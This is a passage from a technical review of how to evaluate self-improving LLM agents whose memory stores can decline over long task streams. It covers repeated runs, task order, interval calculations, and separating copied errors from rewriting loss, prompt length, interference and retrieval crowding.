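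Two of these frameworks also produced convincing drift curves on the model GLM-5.3. The figures are cumulative differences between Evolving and Frozen:

| Framework | After 25% of the stream | After 50% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | +3.25 | −0.91 | −3.90 |
| ZCode | −3.12 | +0.15 | +5.95 |

OpenCode's figures look like the result of a deteriorating memory store, and ZCode's look like steady learning, but neither framework had a working step for writing lessons between tasks. These curves were chosen to illustrate different patterns, so they are not typical, but they show how easily a single pair of runs can suggest a plausible story. A researcher should compare two runs under identical conditions before interpreting any drift curve.

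Cumulative figures can also understate the swings. The Adaptive Auto-Harness framework, which does revise its memory, had differences of +4.30, −4.68 and +1.23 at the same three points on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. If each quarter contained the same number of tasks, the difference was about −13.7 within the second quarter alone and about +7.1 over the second half.

### Hippo: memory that helps and then harms

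*Hippo* has a better test of long-term decline, because it uses the same tasks at every checkpoint. The paper ran every method on the same 450 coding tasks in the same order, using GPT-5.6 Sol. At each checkpoint, it retested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the stream and also tested it on 50 fixed tasks that the agent had not seen. The tests did not change the memory.

Two existing methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, began above the no-memory level and ended below it on both sets. They fell below it sooner on the unseen tasks. These are the results after 400 tasks:

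| Method | Tasks seen before | Unseen tasks | Entries in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of AWM and ReasoningBank | 62% | 60% | 270 (AWM), 665 (ReasoningBank) |
| Hippo, adding entries only | 72% | 66% | |
| Hippo | 86% | 82% | 83 |

Each set has only 50 tasks, so each task is worth 2 percentage points, and two or three tasks could account for a small drop below the no-memory baseline. The tasks were also run in only one order.

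The authors tested their own method against two rivals, which they set up themselves using the official versions. A team usually has more reason to tune its own method. This concern applies less to the comparison between the two forms of Hippo, because the same team built both. The full version, which can also delete and replace entries, scored 14 points higher on the old tasks and 16 points higher on the new ones.

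The paper also has a result that resembles the invented stream. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the same model, ReasoningBank averaged 82.5% and the agent without memory averaged 81.5%, so from the averages alone ReasoningBank looks harmless or slightly useful. In the checkpoint experiment, the agent with ReasoningBank ended up scoring lower than the agent without memory. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments use partly different tasks, but an average over a whole stream would not have shown the decline.

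### UMEM: slower decline than its rivals

*UMEM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write and manage another model's memory. During training, it scores each candidate lesson by trying similar questions with and without the lesson. A lesson gains a point if it turns a wrong answer right and loses one if it turns a right answer wrong, with a bonus for reaching a right answer in fewer words. In effect, this calculates a memory gap for each lesson.

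Ye and colleagues then run the agent through science questions and household tasks without ever resetting its memory, and plot cumulative accuracy. In the abstract they claim a "monotonic growth curve", but in discussing this experiment they describe a slower decline than in two rival methods, ReMem and Memp. ReMem declined fastest, which they attribute to bad memories that the agent keeps reusing.

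Their other results make that explanation less certain. They tested three models on each of the two kinds of task, and ReMem's overall accuracy was higher than the no-memory agent's in five of the six cases. With GPT-5.1 on the household tasks, ReMem scored 73.1% and the no-memory agent scored 61.9%. ReMem may still have done harm late in the stream, since that might not show in an overall average. But the later tasks may also have been harder, with ReMem helping throughout. Telling which happened requires the no-memory agent's accuracy curve on the same tasks, and Ye and colleagues' discussion compares the memory methods only with one another.

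A second experiment repeats the same household tasks ten times with GPT-5.1, so difficulty stays constant while the memory continues to change. UMEM had the highest success rate in every pass, though its rate dipped and recovered. The design is useful for studying copied mistakes because, from the second pass onward, the most similar record in the store may be the agent's own earlier attempt at the same task. It is less informative about new tasks. Here too, the authors were testing their own method.

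### Why the gap falls

If the gap falls by more than repeated runs would produce by chance, and the tasks are comparable, memory is harming the agent's later work. The cause could still be something other than error propagation. *Hippo* suggests two reasons why rival systems decline: the agent keeps retrieving misleading records, and new records crowd useful ones out of the search results. Deleting and merging records would help with both, so Hippo's better scores don't show which one was responsible. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent could lose old skills just because an update had removed a correct note. Repeatedly rewriting lessons can also damage them, even if the original episodes were sound.

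*PAST-Bench* (2026) runs each group of tasks with and without saved experience. It warns that a difference in accuracy alone is insufficient evidence that an agent has learned from experience, and it looks for separate evidence of the mechanism. A drop in accuracy with memory on is likewise insufficient evidence that memory caused harm. *Delivered, Not Used* identified 87 memory-on attempts that failed on problems the agent had solved in all four runs without memory, and only one of those attempts contained a harmful use of a record.

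The records sometimes suggest a likely cause. In an early version of Hippo, an agent had to find which of a user's code repositories had more than 100 stars. The model that wrote the lessons could see the reference answer, "N/A", and it wrote a lesson telling the agent to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. In three later tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and returned "N/A", although the correct answers were repository names, and all eight attempts at each task failed. In a later version, the model wrote a lesson about sorting the repositories by stars, and all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks succeeded. This looks very much like error propagation, but the developers had changed both the model's access to reference answers and the choice of episodes it learned from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bad lesson.

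## Task order and variation between runs

The misleading EvoLink-Bench drift curves each came from a single pair of runs. Repeating the runs is the main protection against such chance results. An agent with memory may need more repeats than one without, because chance affects what it stores as well as what it answers.

### How chance gets into the store

Agents' results vary between runs even without memory. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs began with identical reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in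 a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

By chance, an agent may fail a task in one run and succeed at it in another. Without memory, this affects only that task's result. With memory, the agent stores a failure in one run and a success in the other, so it retrieves different records for similar tasks later. The results of those tasks then influence what it stores next. Task results within a run are therefore not independent.

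A little shared luck has a large effect. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). Let v be the average of this over N tasks, and let ρ be the average correlation between the chance variation in two tasks' results. Then, approximately:

variance of a run's accuracy = (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For an agent without memory, ρ should be zero. With v = 0.06 and 200 tasks, the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs is then 1.7 percentage points. If ρ is just 0.02, the standard deviation is 3.9 points. Lengthening the stream to 1,000 tasks reduces it to 0.8 points when ρ is zero, but only to 3.5 points when ρ is 0.02, so adding runs is much more effective than lengthening the stream when outcomes are correlated.

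This makes the run, not the task, the unit to repeat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a significance test that correctly compared two observed runs but could not establish that the underlying methods differed. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) suggests resampling tasks to put an interval around the difference between two agents. This works for agents without memory, but in a task stream it ignores the luck shared by tasks in the same run, so the interval can be much too narrow.

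### Three runs per setting

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of UMEM, measured this variation directly in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They retested AWM and ReasoningBank. AWM creates workflows only from successful episodes and puts all of them into the prompt. ReasoningBank writes lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones.

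The tests were WebArena (812 web-browsing tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require understanding images), and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The main experiments used GPT-5-mini, with three runs per setting. After each task, the lesson-writing model received the benchmark's own evaluation of the result.

| Average success rate | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
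| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| AWM | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena has a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 23% of such experiments. After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07.

*ReasoningBank* (2025), which introduced the method, reported a much larger gain of 7.2 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when the starting agent is stronger, but this may be only part of the reason. Memory added just 2.0 points when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the 7.2-point gain, even though their no-memory agent was only slightly stronger than the original one (49.0% against 46.7%). The two experiments also used different software around the model and different numbers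 of tasks, which could help explain the gap.

The three benchmarks cover 12 domains, so two memory methods give 24 comparisons with the no-memory agent. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11. In the most extreme domain, ReasoningBank's best and worst runs were 10.4 points apart.

The count of 17 is suggestive, but each comparison is weak evidence on its own. With three runs per method, a conventional test can distinguish two standard deviations only if one is at least about six times the other, which is true in only one of the 24 comparisons. The two methods are also compared against the same no-memory runs, so if those runs happened to vary little, both methods look more variable. In one SCUBA domain, the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.3 points, and both methods appeared at least five times as variable.

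The evidence was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance differences can accumulate in a memory store, but these experiments do not establish how much variation they usually add.

### Putting an interval around a gain

On WebArena's GitLab domain, a code-hosting site with 180 tasks, the averages in the default order were 53.9% without memory and 59.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain of 5.4 points. Ye and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.98 and 3.34, respectively, which can be used to calculate the uncertainty in that gain.

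1. **Correct the standard deviations.** The usual estimate divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, where n is the number of runs. For three runs, it can never be less than half the range. The no-memory runs have a range of 4.44 points, and 1.98 is less than half of that, so the published figures appear to divide by n. Multiplying by √(3/2) gives 2.42 and 4.09.
2. **Calculate the standard error of the difference.** This is √(2.42²/3 + 4.09²/3), or about 2.74 points.
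3. **Multiply by the right factor.** The familiar factor for a 95% interval, 1.96, assumes that the standard deviations are known. Welch's method allows for estimating two unequal ones, and for these six runs it gives about 3.05.

The margin is 8.4 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 13.8. Using 1.96 without the correction would give an interval from 1.0 to 9.8 and make the gain look established.

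If the standard deviations stayed the same, more runs would narrow the interval as follows:

| Runs of each agent | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.4 |
| 6 | ±4.5 |
| 10 | ±3.2 |
| 20 | ±2.2 |

Ye and colleagues extended this comparison to six runs. The GitLab gain became 4.6 points, with a margin of about 3.3 points by the same calculation, so the interval excludes zero. But GitLab is one of six WebArena domains, and they found significant differences in both directions among the six, so reporting GitLab alone would mean choosing a favorable result.

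Before an experiment starts, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs it needs. For agents with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and detecting a 1-point difference with the same probability takes 36. With the corrected GitLab figures, the same formula gives about 45 runs per agent for a 2-point difference and 8 for a 5-point difference.

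### What shuffling did

Earlier studies of these methods ran the tasks in order of their ID numbers. Ye and colleagues found that this order often goes roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three task lists they plotted, the no-memory agent's success rate over 30 tasks began at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. They suspect that the benchmark writers started with simpler tasks. An agent that follows this order can store many successes before it reaches the harder tasks.

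They then ran both methods on two random shuffles, again with three runs each:

| | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

When the tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena became an average loss of about 4.5 points, but it did slightly better on VisualWebArena. GitLab had one of the largest reversals. ReasoningBank averaged 45.7% and 46.3% there on the two shuffles, and all six shuffled runs scored below the no-memory average. For the first shuffle, the interval calculation gives a loss of 8.2 points with a margin of about 5, so three runs were enough to detect an effect of this size.

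The WebArena comparison uses one set of no-memory scores for all three orders, which leaves a gap in the controls. If a website keeps changes from earlier tasks, shuffling could make the tasks harder even for an agent without memory. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) checks for this in its own stream by shuffling the tasks and rerunning an agent that accumulates no experience, and it reports an equivalent score. Li and colleagues likewise found only minor variation across orders when their system ran without memory.

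Shuffling could separate similar tasks as well as mix easy tasks with hard ones, so the experiment also doesn't show that difficulty is what matters about the default order. In *Evo-Memory*, the ReMem method performed well in both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order, with success rates of up to 94% in the latter. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) found that its method beat a rival in both of those orders and in a random one, where its lead was largest. Running the WebArena tasks from hard to easy, while keeping similar tasks together, would help distinguish the effect of difficulty from the effect of grouping similar tasks.

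### Missing information as a partial explanation

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's lessons and proposed underspecification as a cause, meaning that the model writing the lessons lacked information about the task or the environment. For instance, it had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so it recommended APIs that the agent could not access.

Ambiguous tasks led to other bad lessons. One request mentioned jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asked to see something that could help. The intended task was to find a mouth guard on a shopping site, but the agent gave dental advice and failed. It then stored a lesson about gathering a patient's details before giving medical guidance. Grading errors can also produce wrong lessons. In another task, the agent correctly answered "$0.00", but a bug in the checker required "0" and marked the answer wrong. The resulting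 lesson was to look for the missing order in other accounts. Chance also affects when a bad strategy first enters memory, as with the Haversine distance formula, which spread through some runs on map tasks.

To test their explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria, reports of failed browser actions and clearer instructions about the environment. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffle and by 1.1 points on the second, and held steady in the default order. They report recovering 31% of the loss, which seems to be measured from ReasoningBank's default-order score. Measured from the no-memory score, the recovery is about 44%. The agent still scored 2 to 3 points lower than it did without memory, and some of the recovery depended on grading criteria that ordinary users seldom supply.

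### Separating order from luck

Testing a different task order requires a new run, so the score may change even if the order has no effect. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports success rates from 57.5% to 63.8% for one agent on four shuffles of 600 household tasks. Each shuffle was run only once, so this range combines the effect of order with ordinary variation between runs.

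The same problem affects a more striking result in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, which ran three methods on the same five learning episodes in three orders. SkillOpt ranked first with the original order and last with the reverse order, while SkillBoost did the opposite. The experiment used the same random seeds throughout, but rerunning with the same settings can still give different results, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

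A separate test in that paper ran one frozen SkillBoost store 50 times. The store beat the baseline in 43 runs on a familiar kind of episode and did worse than the baseline in 48 on an unfamiliar kind. These repeats measure variation in how an agent uses a given store, but measuring variation in how it builds one would require starting each run from an empty store.

In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), a study of trained neural networks, task order affected forgetting more than the random seed did. Swapping two of three tasks changed a measure of forgetting by 0.11, whereas retraining in the same order with a new seed changed it by about 0.005.

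Order effects also depend on the method. *TroVE* (2024), which builds a library of reusable program functions, found little variation across five shuffled task orders. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) built stores from shuffled streams and tested the final frozen stores on the same programming problems. Accepting only selected updates reduced the variation between orders, which suggests that accepting every update had caused some of it.

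### A procedure for repeated runs

1. **Choose the orders in advance.** Use at least six random shuffles. Add the default order and a hard-to-easy order if difficulty is of interest, but report them separately, because they are not random samples of possible orders.
2. **Run the memory-on agent at least twice in each order.** Start every run with an empty store and a reset environment, and report every run.
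3. **Repeat the memory-off agent in the same orders.** This measures its own variation and would reveal any effect of order that does not come from memory.
4. **Pair the results by task within each order.** Compare each memory-on run with the average of the memory-off runs in the same order, which gives one memory gap and one drift curve per memory-on run. Averaging the curves over shuffles spreads easy and hard tasks more evenly along the stream.
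5. **Resample whole runs.** Draw orders at random with replacement, then draw memory-on and memory-off runs within each chosen order, keeping all the tasks of a run together. Recalculate the average gap, repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only a few task orders. With six orders, a safer interval treats the average gap for each order as a single observation. Its half-width is 2.57 times the standard deviation of the six averages, divided by √6.

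More orders are usually worth more than extra repeats of the same order. Suppose the order and the luck of the run each contribute a standard deviation of 3 points, and there is enough money for 12 memory-on runs. The standard error of the average score is √(9/number of orders + 9/12):

| Orders | Runs per order | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.2 |

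Running twelve orders once each gives the most precise average, but the researcher cannot then separate the effect of task order from random variation between runs. Running six orders twice each is a reasonable compromise.

### Cost and the single deployment

Ye and colleagues estimate that one pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25 without memory, and they expect memory to add little to that. Running each agent twice in each of six task orders would therefore cost around $600. Repeated runs can be expensive with larger models. The main experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, which used two models, cost an estimated 36,280 yuan at list prices. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups with little computing power.

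Shorter streams can save money. In the example with a correlation of 0.02, one run of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, while the average of five runs of 200 tasks has a standard error of 1.7 points. A few long runs are still necessary to catch harm that appears late. Repeating the memory-off agent less often also saves money. For GitLab, the corrected standard deviations imply that about five of every eight runs should have memory on. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that each extra run helps less than the one before, particularly when there are many tasks, but its calculation applies to agents whose tasks are independent.

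Ye and colleagues describe deployment as a "single, irreversible run", so an average over many runs may not describe what any user will experience. This makes the spread between runs more important, because the operator needs to know how badly one run could go.

The six GitLab runs in the default order give rough 95% prediction intervals for one further run, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The intervals are about 50% to 67% with ReasoningBank and 49% to 58% without memory. More test runs would make these intervals more reliable but would not make a single deployment less variable. The intervals apply only if tasks arrive in the default order. On the two shuffled orders, ReasoningBank averaged about 46%, which is more relevant to an operator whose users send requests in no particular order.

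## Separating copied errors from other causes of decline

A memory gap that shrinks or turns negative has at least five possible causes, and they can all produce the same drift curve:

- The prompt gets longer as the store grows, and the model works less well with long prompts.
- A model keeps rewriting the stored lessons and loses useful detail each time.
- Lessons from one type of task mislead the agent on another type (interference).
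- The store fills up with similar records, so a search often misses the right one.
- The agent follows a wrong record and repeats its error.

Only the last of these is error propagation, but the others can lead to it. For example, a careless rewrite can turn a correct lesson into a wrong one, which the agent then follows.

Lee and colleagues traced about half of the 355 failures they examined to memory, and these cases give a rough idea of how common copied errors are relative to other memory problems. According to their language-model judge, the agent followed a wrong record in 70 cases, applied a correct record to a task outside its scope in 41, misused a correct record in 45, and followed one record while the store held a better one in 28. The proportions varied by memory method, with wrong records accounting for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of AWM's 68. The judge relied on the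 agent's written reasoning, so it could have missed records that influenced the agent without appearing there.

### When every stored solution is correct

Zhang, Lin and colleagues test several of these causes in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In their main experiments, the lessons come from successful runs or from correct solutions that the researchers supply, so any wrong record must come from the model that writes the lessons. The agent also reads the whole store before each test task, so a failed search cannot explain a decline.

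Their own test environment, ARC-AGI Stream, consists of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows several grids before and after a hidden change, and the agent must write a program that makes the same change. Each puzzle belongs to one of six families, which determines which objects change (the largest one, say, or those inside a frame), and uses one of seven "skills," which determines what happens to them, such as recoloring or mirroring. The researchers know the family of every puzzle, so they can tell when a lesson mixes up two families.

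GPT-5.4 received the correct programs for 400 puzzles and then attempted 50 new ones from the same families. These are averages over ten runs:

| What the agent has in memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons, updated after every puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons, updated after every 32 puzzles | 59.0% |
| The correct programs themselves | 76.6% |

When the agent updated its memory after every puzzle, its accuracy was 51.8% after 100 puzzles and 41.0% after 200. It finished slightly ahead of the agent with no memory, but the difference could be due to chance. The lessons therefore lost most of the value of the solutions they were drawn from, but on these puzzles they did not clearly make the agent less accurate than having no memory.

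The same comparison works on other tasks. In ALFWorld, a household simulator, lessons that a model updated batch by batch led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than lessons it wrote in one pass. Both sets of lessons came from the same successful runs, so the difference comes from how the model processed them. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate with AWM's workflows fell from 0.64 when they came from 8 examples to 0.20 when they came from 128. The agent without memory also scored 0.20. The success rate fell much less with raw episodes from the same store.

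Zhang and colleagues also used the coding framework OpenCode to let four models manage their own memory. The models could freely inspect, revise and delete records.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The paper describes all four as falling to or below their no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above it. Each peak is the best of several checkpoints on 50 puzzles, so it probably includes some luck, and a later score would tend to be lower even if the store stayed equally good. GPT-5.5's final score, five puzzles below its no-memory score, is more interesting than its peak, which was just one puzzle above.

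The same problem affects a broader test of seven memory methods, which measures the drop from each method's peak score to its score at step 400. This drop can't be negative, so a small one, such as the 0.9 points that a method called Letta lost on WebShop, means little. But ACE's drop of 50 points on AppWorld, a simulator of everyday apps, is much too large to be luck.

### The 19 solved puzzles

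In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-5.4 retried 19 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles that it had already solved without memory, this time using lessons it had written from their correct solutions. After ten rounds of updating its lessons one puzzle at a time, it solved 10 of the 19 (52.6%). With lessons from all 19 at once, it solved 18. The abstract and the project's web page state that the model fails on 54% of the puzzles, but the body of the paper reports that accuracy falls to about 54%, which is close to the 10 out of 19.

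In one such run, the final store contained a single lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. On a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color, the model got all ten test grids right without this lesson, but got all ten wrong when it followed the lesson and looked for a frame.

However, the starting point of 100% exaggerates the fall. When researchers select puzzles because a model solved them and then run the model again, they should expect a lower score even without memory, because some of the first successes were lucky.

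The ten no-memory runs allow a rough estimate of this effect. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 19.3 of the 50 test puzzles, so the 19 may well be the ones it solved in a single run. If p is its chance of solving a given puzzle and puzzles are independent, the variance in the number solved is the sum of p(1 − p). The standard deviation between runs was about 1.8 puzzles, so the sum of p² is about 19.3 − 1.8², or 16.1. A second attempt at the puzzles solved in one run should then succeed 16.1/19.3 of the time, or 83%. Ten runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, but if 1.8 is right, chance would explain about 17 of the 47 points lost.

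Repeating the experiment ten times also reduced the single pass's advantage over one-at-a-time updates from 42 percentage points to 14. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with a single pass and 55.8% with one-at-a-time updates, a difference still much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

A larger comparison on 33 puzzles is fairer, because it averages the no-memory score over ten runs instead of fixing it at 100%:

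| | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 20-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop from the first pass to the tenth is nearly as large, and it doesn't depend on the no-memory score.

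The last column is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe the 33 as puzzles with a no-memory success rate of at least 50%. But 58.5% of 33 is 19.3, exactly the average number solved among all 50 test puzzles, so the 33 appear to be every puzzle that the model solved at least once without memory. In that case, the way the puzzles were selected guarantees the score of 33 out of 33, and the model would probably fail to solve a few of them in another ten runs without memory. The comparison would also leave out 17 puzzles on which memory could only have helped.

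### Which part of an update does the damage

When a model updates its lessons, it can lose information in several ways. It may leave something out when it first writes a lesson, copy a mistake from an earlier lesson that it can see, or spoil a good lesson by editing it. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues streamed the same puzzles in the same order and changed what the model could do at each update:

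| What the model can do after each puzzle | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct programs and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Two comparisons in this table each change only one thing. Forbidding rewriting, while still allowing deletion, raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by 20 points. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but these two effects are about equal.

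The first and last scores are ten-run averages, and the paper gives no measure of variation for the three in between. Accuracy with rewriting had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, so the difference between 43.2% and 50.0% could easily be chance. The 20-point differences are less likely to be.

Hiding earlier lessons did not help when the model received eight puzzles per update. After 100 puzzles, accuracy was 52% with the lessons hidden and 60% with them visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that sees its earlier lessons may repeat their mistakes, but can also see where new material belongs. The model has 400 chances to repeat a mistake with one puzzle per update, compared with 50 with eight. Without seeing its earlier lessons, the model also can't avoid duplicating them, and in this setting the store of lessons eventually became too large for the prompt.

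The remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, may reflect an advantage of code over prose rather than what the model loses when it first writes a lesson. When the researchers stored the raw solutions as ordinary prose instead of code, accuracy was 70.4%.

Of these effects, the effect of visible lessons is the closest to compounding, because a model can carry a mistake from one lesson into the next. The averages don't show which mistakes it carried over. Identifying them requires a log of the lessons the model could see at each update.

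Another way to measure lossy rewriting is to track individual facts. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) does this for agents that read a long text in pieces and revise their notes after each one. It measures how often the information needed for a question enters the notes and how often it is still there at the end. For one agent, the first rate stayed steady as texts grew from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), but the second fell below 30%. Researchers can do the same in a task stream by recording when a useful lesson first appears and checking for it in later copies of the store.

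Zhang and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, in which a small model rewrote a store of lessons 200 times, keeping at most 50 lessons. After 20 updates, one lesson contained the correct advice that an agent can cool an object by holding it and using the fridge, without putting it inside. After 200 updates, no lesson contained this advice. In a separate run, a single update merged 50 lessons into one, and the number of test tasks an agent solved fell from 37 to 24 out of 48. A longer prompt can't have caused that drop, because the merge made the prompt much shorter.

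### Prompt length

The direct way to test the effect of prompt length is to add text unrelated to the task. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) finds that neutral filler does no harm when a model has to retrieve a fact from a long prompt, and that competing information causes most of the loss people associate with length. Blank padding did lower scores on a knowledge test, so it is a poor control.

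Researchers can also shorten the prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives agents the same sequence of operations with either the full history or a condensed one. If accuracy falls with the number of operations even with the condensed history, prompt length isn't the cause.

Zhang and colleagues padded their prompts with unsolved puzzles. As the average prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 28.2% to 24.6% for GPT-5.4. Neither change is statistically significant, although the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 extends to a loss of about 8 points. When the padding included solutions, three models lost between 1.6 and 2.2 points as the prompt grew from about 251,000 to 733,000 tokens.

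These tests don't include a short prompt. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with no memory, 10 points more than it did with 99,000 tokens of padding. The first 99,000 tokens may have lowered the score more than the next 690,000 did, unless the two setups differed in some other way. An unpadded run in the same setup would settle this. But length probably doesn't explain the main decline, because the lessons took up less space than the raw solutions and produced much lower scores.

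Performance can also drop because the prompt has become too long for the model to accept. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay ran GPT-5.4-mini through 5,000 crafting tasks with a growing memory store that was included in full in the prompt. The agent solved 2 to 4 of 50 test tasks at each checkpoint up to task 2,000, and none from task 2,250 onward. Between those two checkpoints, the memory text grew from 259,000 to 291,000 tokens, passing the model's limit of 272,000, and the system began to reject the prompts. On a drift curve, this would look like a sudden collapse in memory quality, but a log of prompt lengths and rejected calls is enough to identify the cause.

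### Interference between task types

Comparing separate stores with a shared one, as AgentStream does, measures interference. The average difference there was small.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory. Two versions of an agent worked through 15 types of task. One wrote its lessons only from the current type, and the other from every type so far. By the end, the total score of the version with combined lessons was 203 points lower. That version also accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast, according to a language-model judge. However, it had to compress far more experience, so some of the difference may come from information lost in rewriting.

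The ALFWorld store shows what interference can look like. After 200 updates, 21 of its 38 lessons began with an instruction to light the target with a desk lamp, but only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved looking at something under a lamp. The largest of three test agents solved 41 tasks with the original store and 22 with the final one, compared with 19 without memory. The lamp advice suits one type of task, and it had replaced advice about the others. Testing each lesson separately on its own task type and on the others would show whether it is wrong or only applied to the wrong tasks.

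### Retrieval from a crowded store

An agent's memory search can fail because the memory store is large or because its records are too similar. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by fixing the number of added records and changing how they relate to the task. In each of its 50 travel-planning cases, an older record is out of date and the agent should follow a newer one. The agent retrieves three records, either by matching words or by comparing embeddings. Before any records were added, it followed the newer record 84% of the time.

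| Eight records added | Word search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| On unrelated subjects | 82% | 66% |
| Repeating the old history | 50% | 38% |
| Giving conflicting values for the same detail | 34% | 40% |

The number of stored records is a poor guide to how much harm they do. With word search, unrelated records made almost no difference, while the same number of conflicting records cut the success rate by more than half. In a separate test, adding harmless records to grow the store from about 3 to 135 lowered average success only from 51% to 46%.

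The researchers then split each success rate into two parts:

chance of success = chance of retrieving the right record × chance of following it once retrieved

When word search was used with conflicting records, it found the right record 34% of the time, and the agent always followed that record when it had it. When embedding search was used with repeated history, it found the right record 48% of the time, and the agent succeeded in 79% of those cases, so some failures happened after a successful search. A researcher can separate these two kinds of failure in a task stream by logging what each search returns, and can then test whether the search caused the failures by putting the right record into the prompt by hand.

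Crowding and copied errors can occur together. In 66% of the cases with conflicting records, word search returned at least one conflicting record but not the correct one, so the agent had only outdated or misleading information to follow.

If crowding causes collapse, a store should become crowded before accuracy falls. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay tested this on 805 saved copies of memory stores that Zhang and colleagues had released. The copies came from 154 runs with 13 memory methods. They measured crowding mainly by the average cosine similarity between all pairs of records. Before looking at the accuracy scores, they also registered 13 other measures, including the distance from each record to its nearest neighbor.

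None of the measures gave a reliable warning of decline. Average similarity changed at the same time as accuracy in the median run. Nearest-neighbor distance changed 50 tasks earlier, but this result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. When decline was defined more loosely, as starting at the checkpoint after the accuracy peak, nearest-neighbor distance again changed 50 tasks earlier, and the result was significant. But the number of records in the store also changed 50 tasks earlier, so counting records would have given the same warning.

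The team next trained two classifiers to predict decline and applied them to the crafting tasks. The classifiers raised false alarms in 57% of their checks on stores with no collapse. They detected only 18% of the failures after the oversized prompt had reduced success to zero. This was a hard test because the classifiers were trained on other environments and the only collapse came from the prompt limit.

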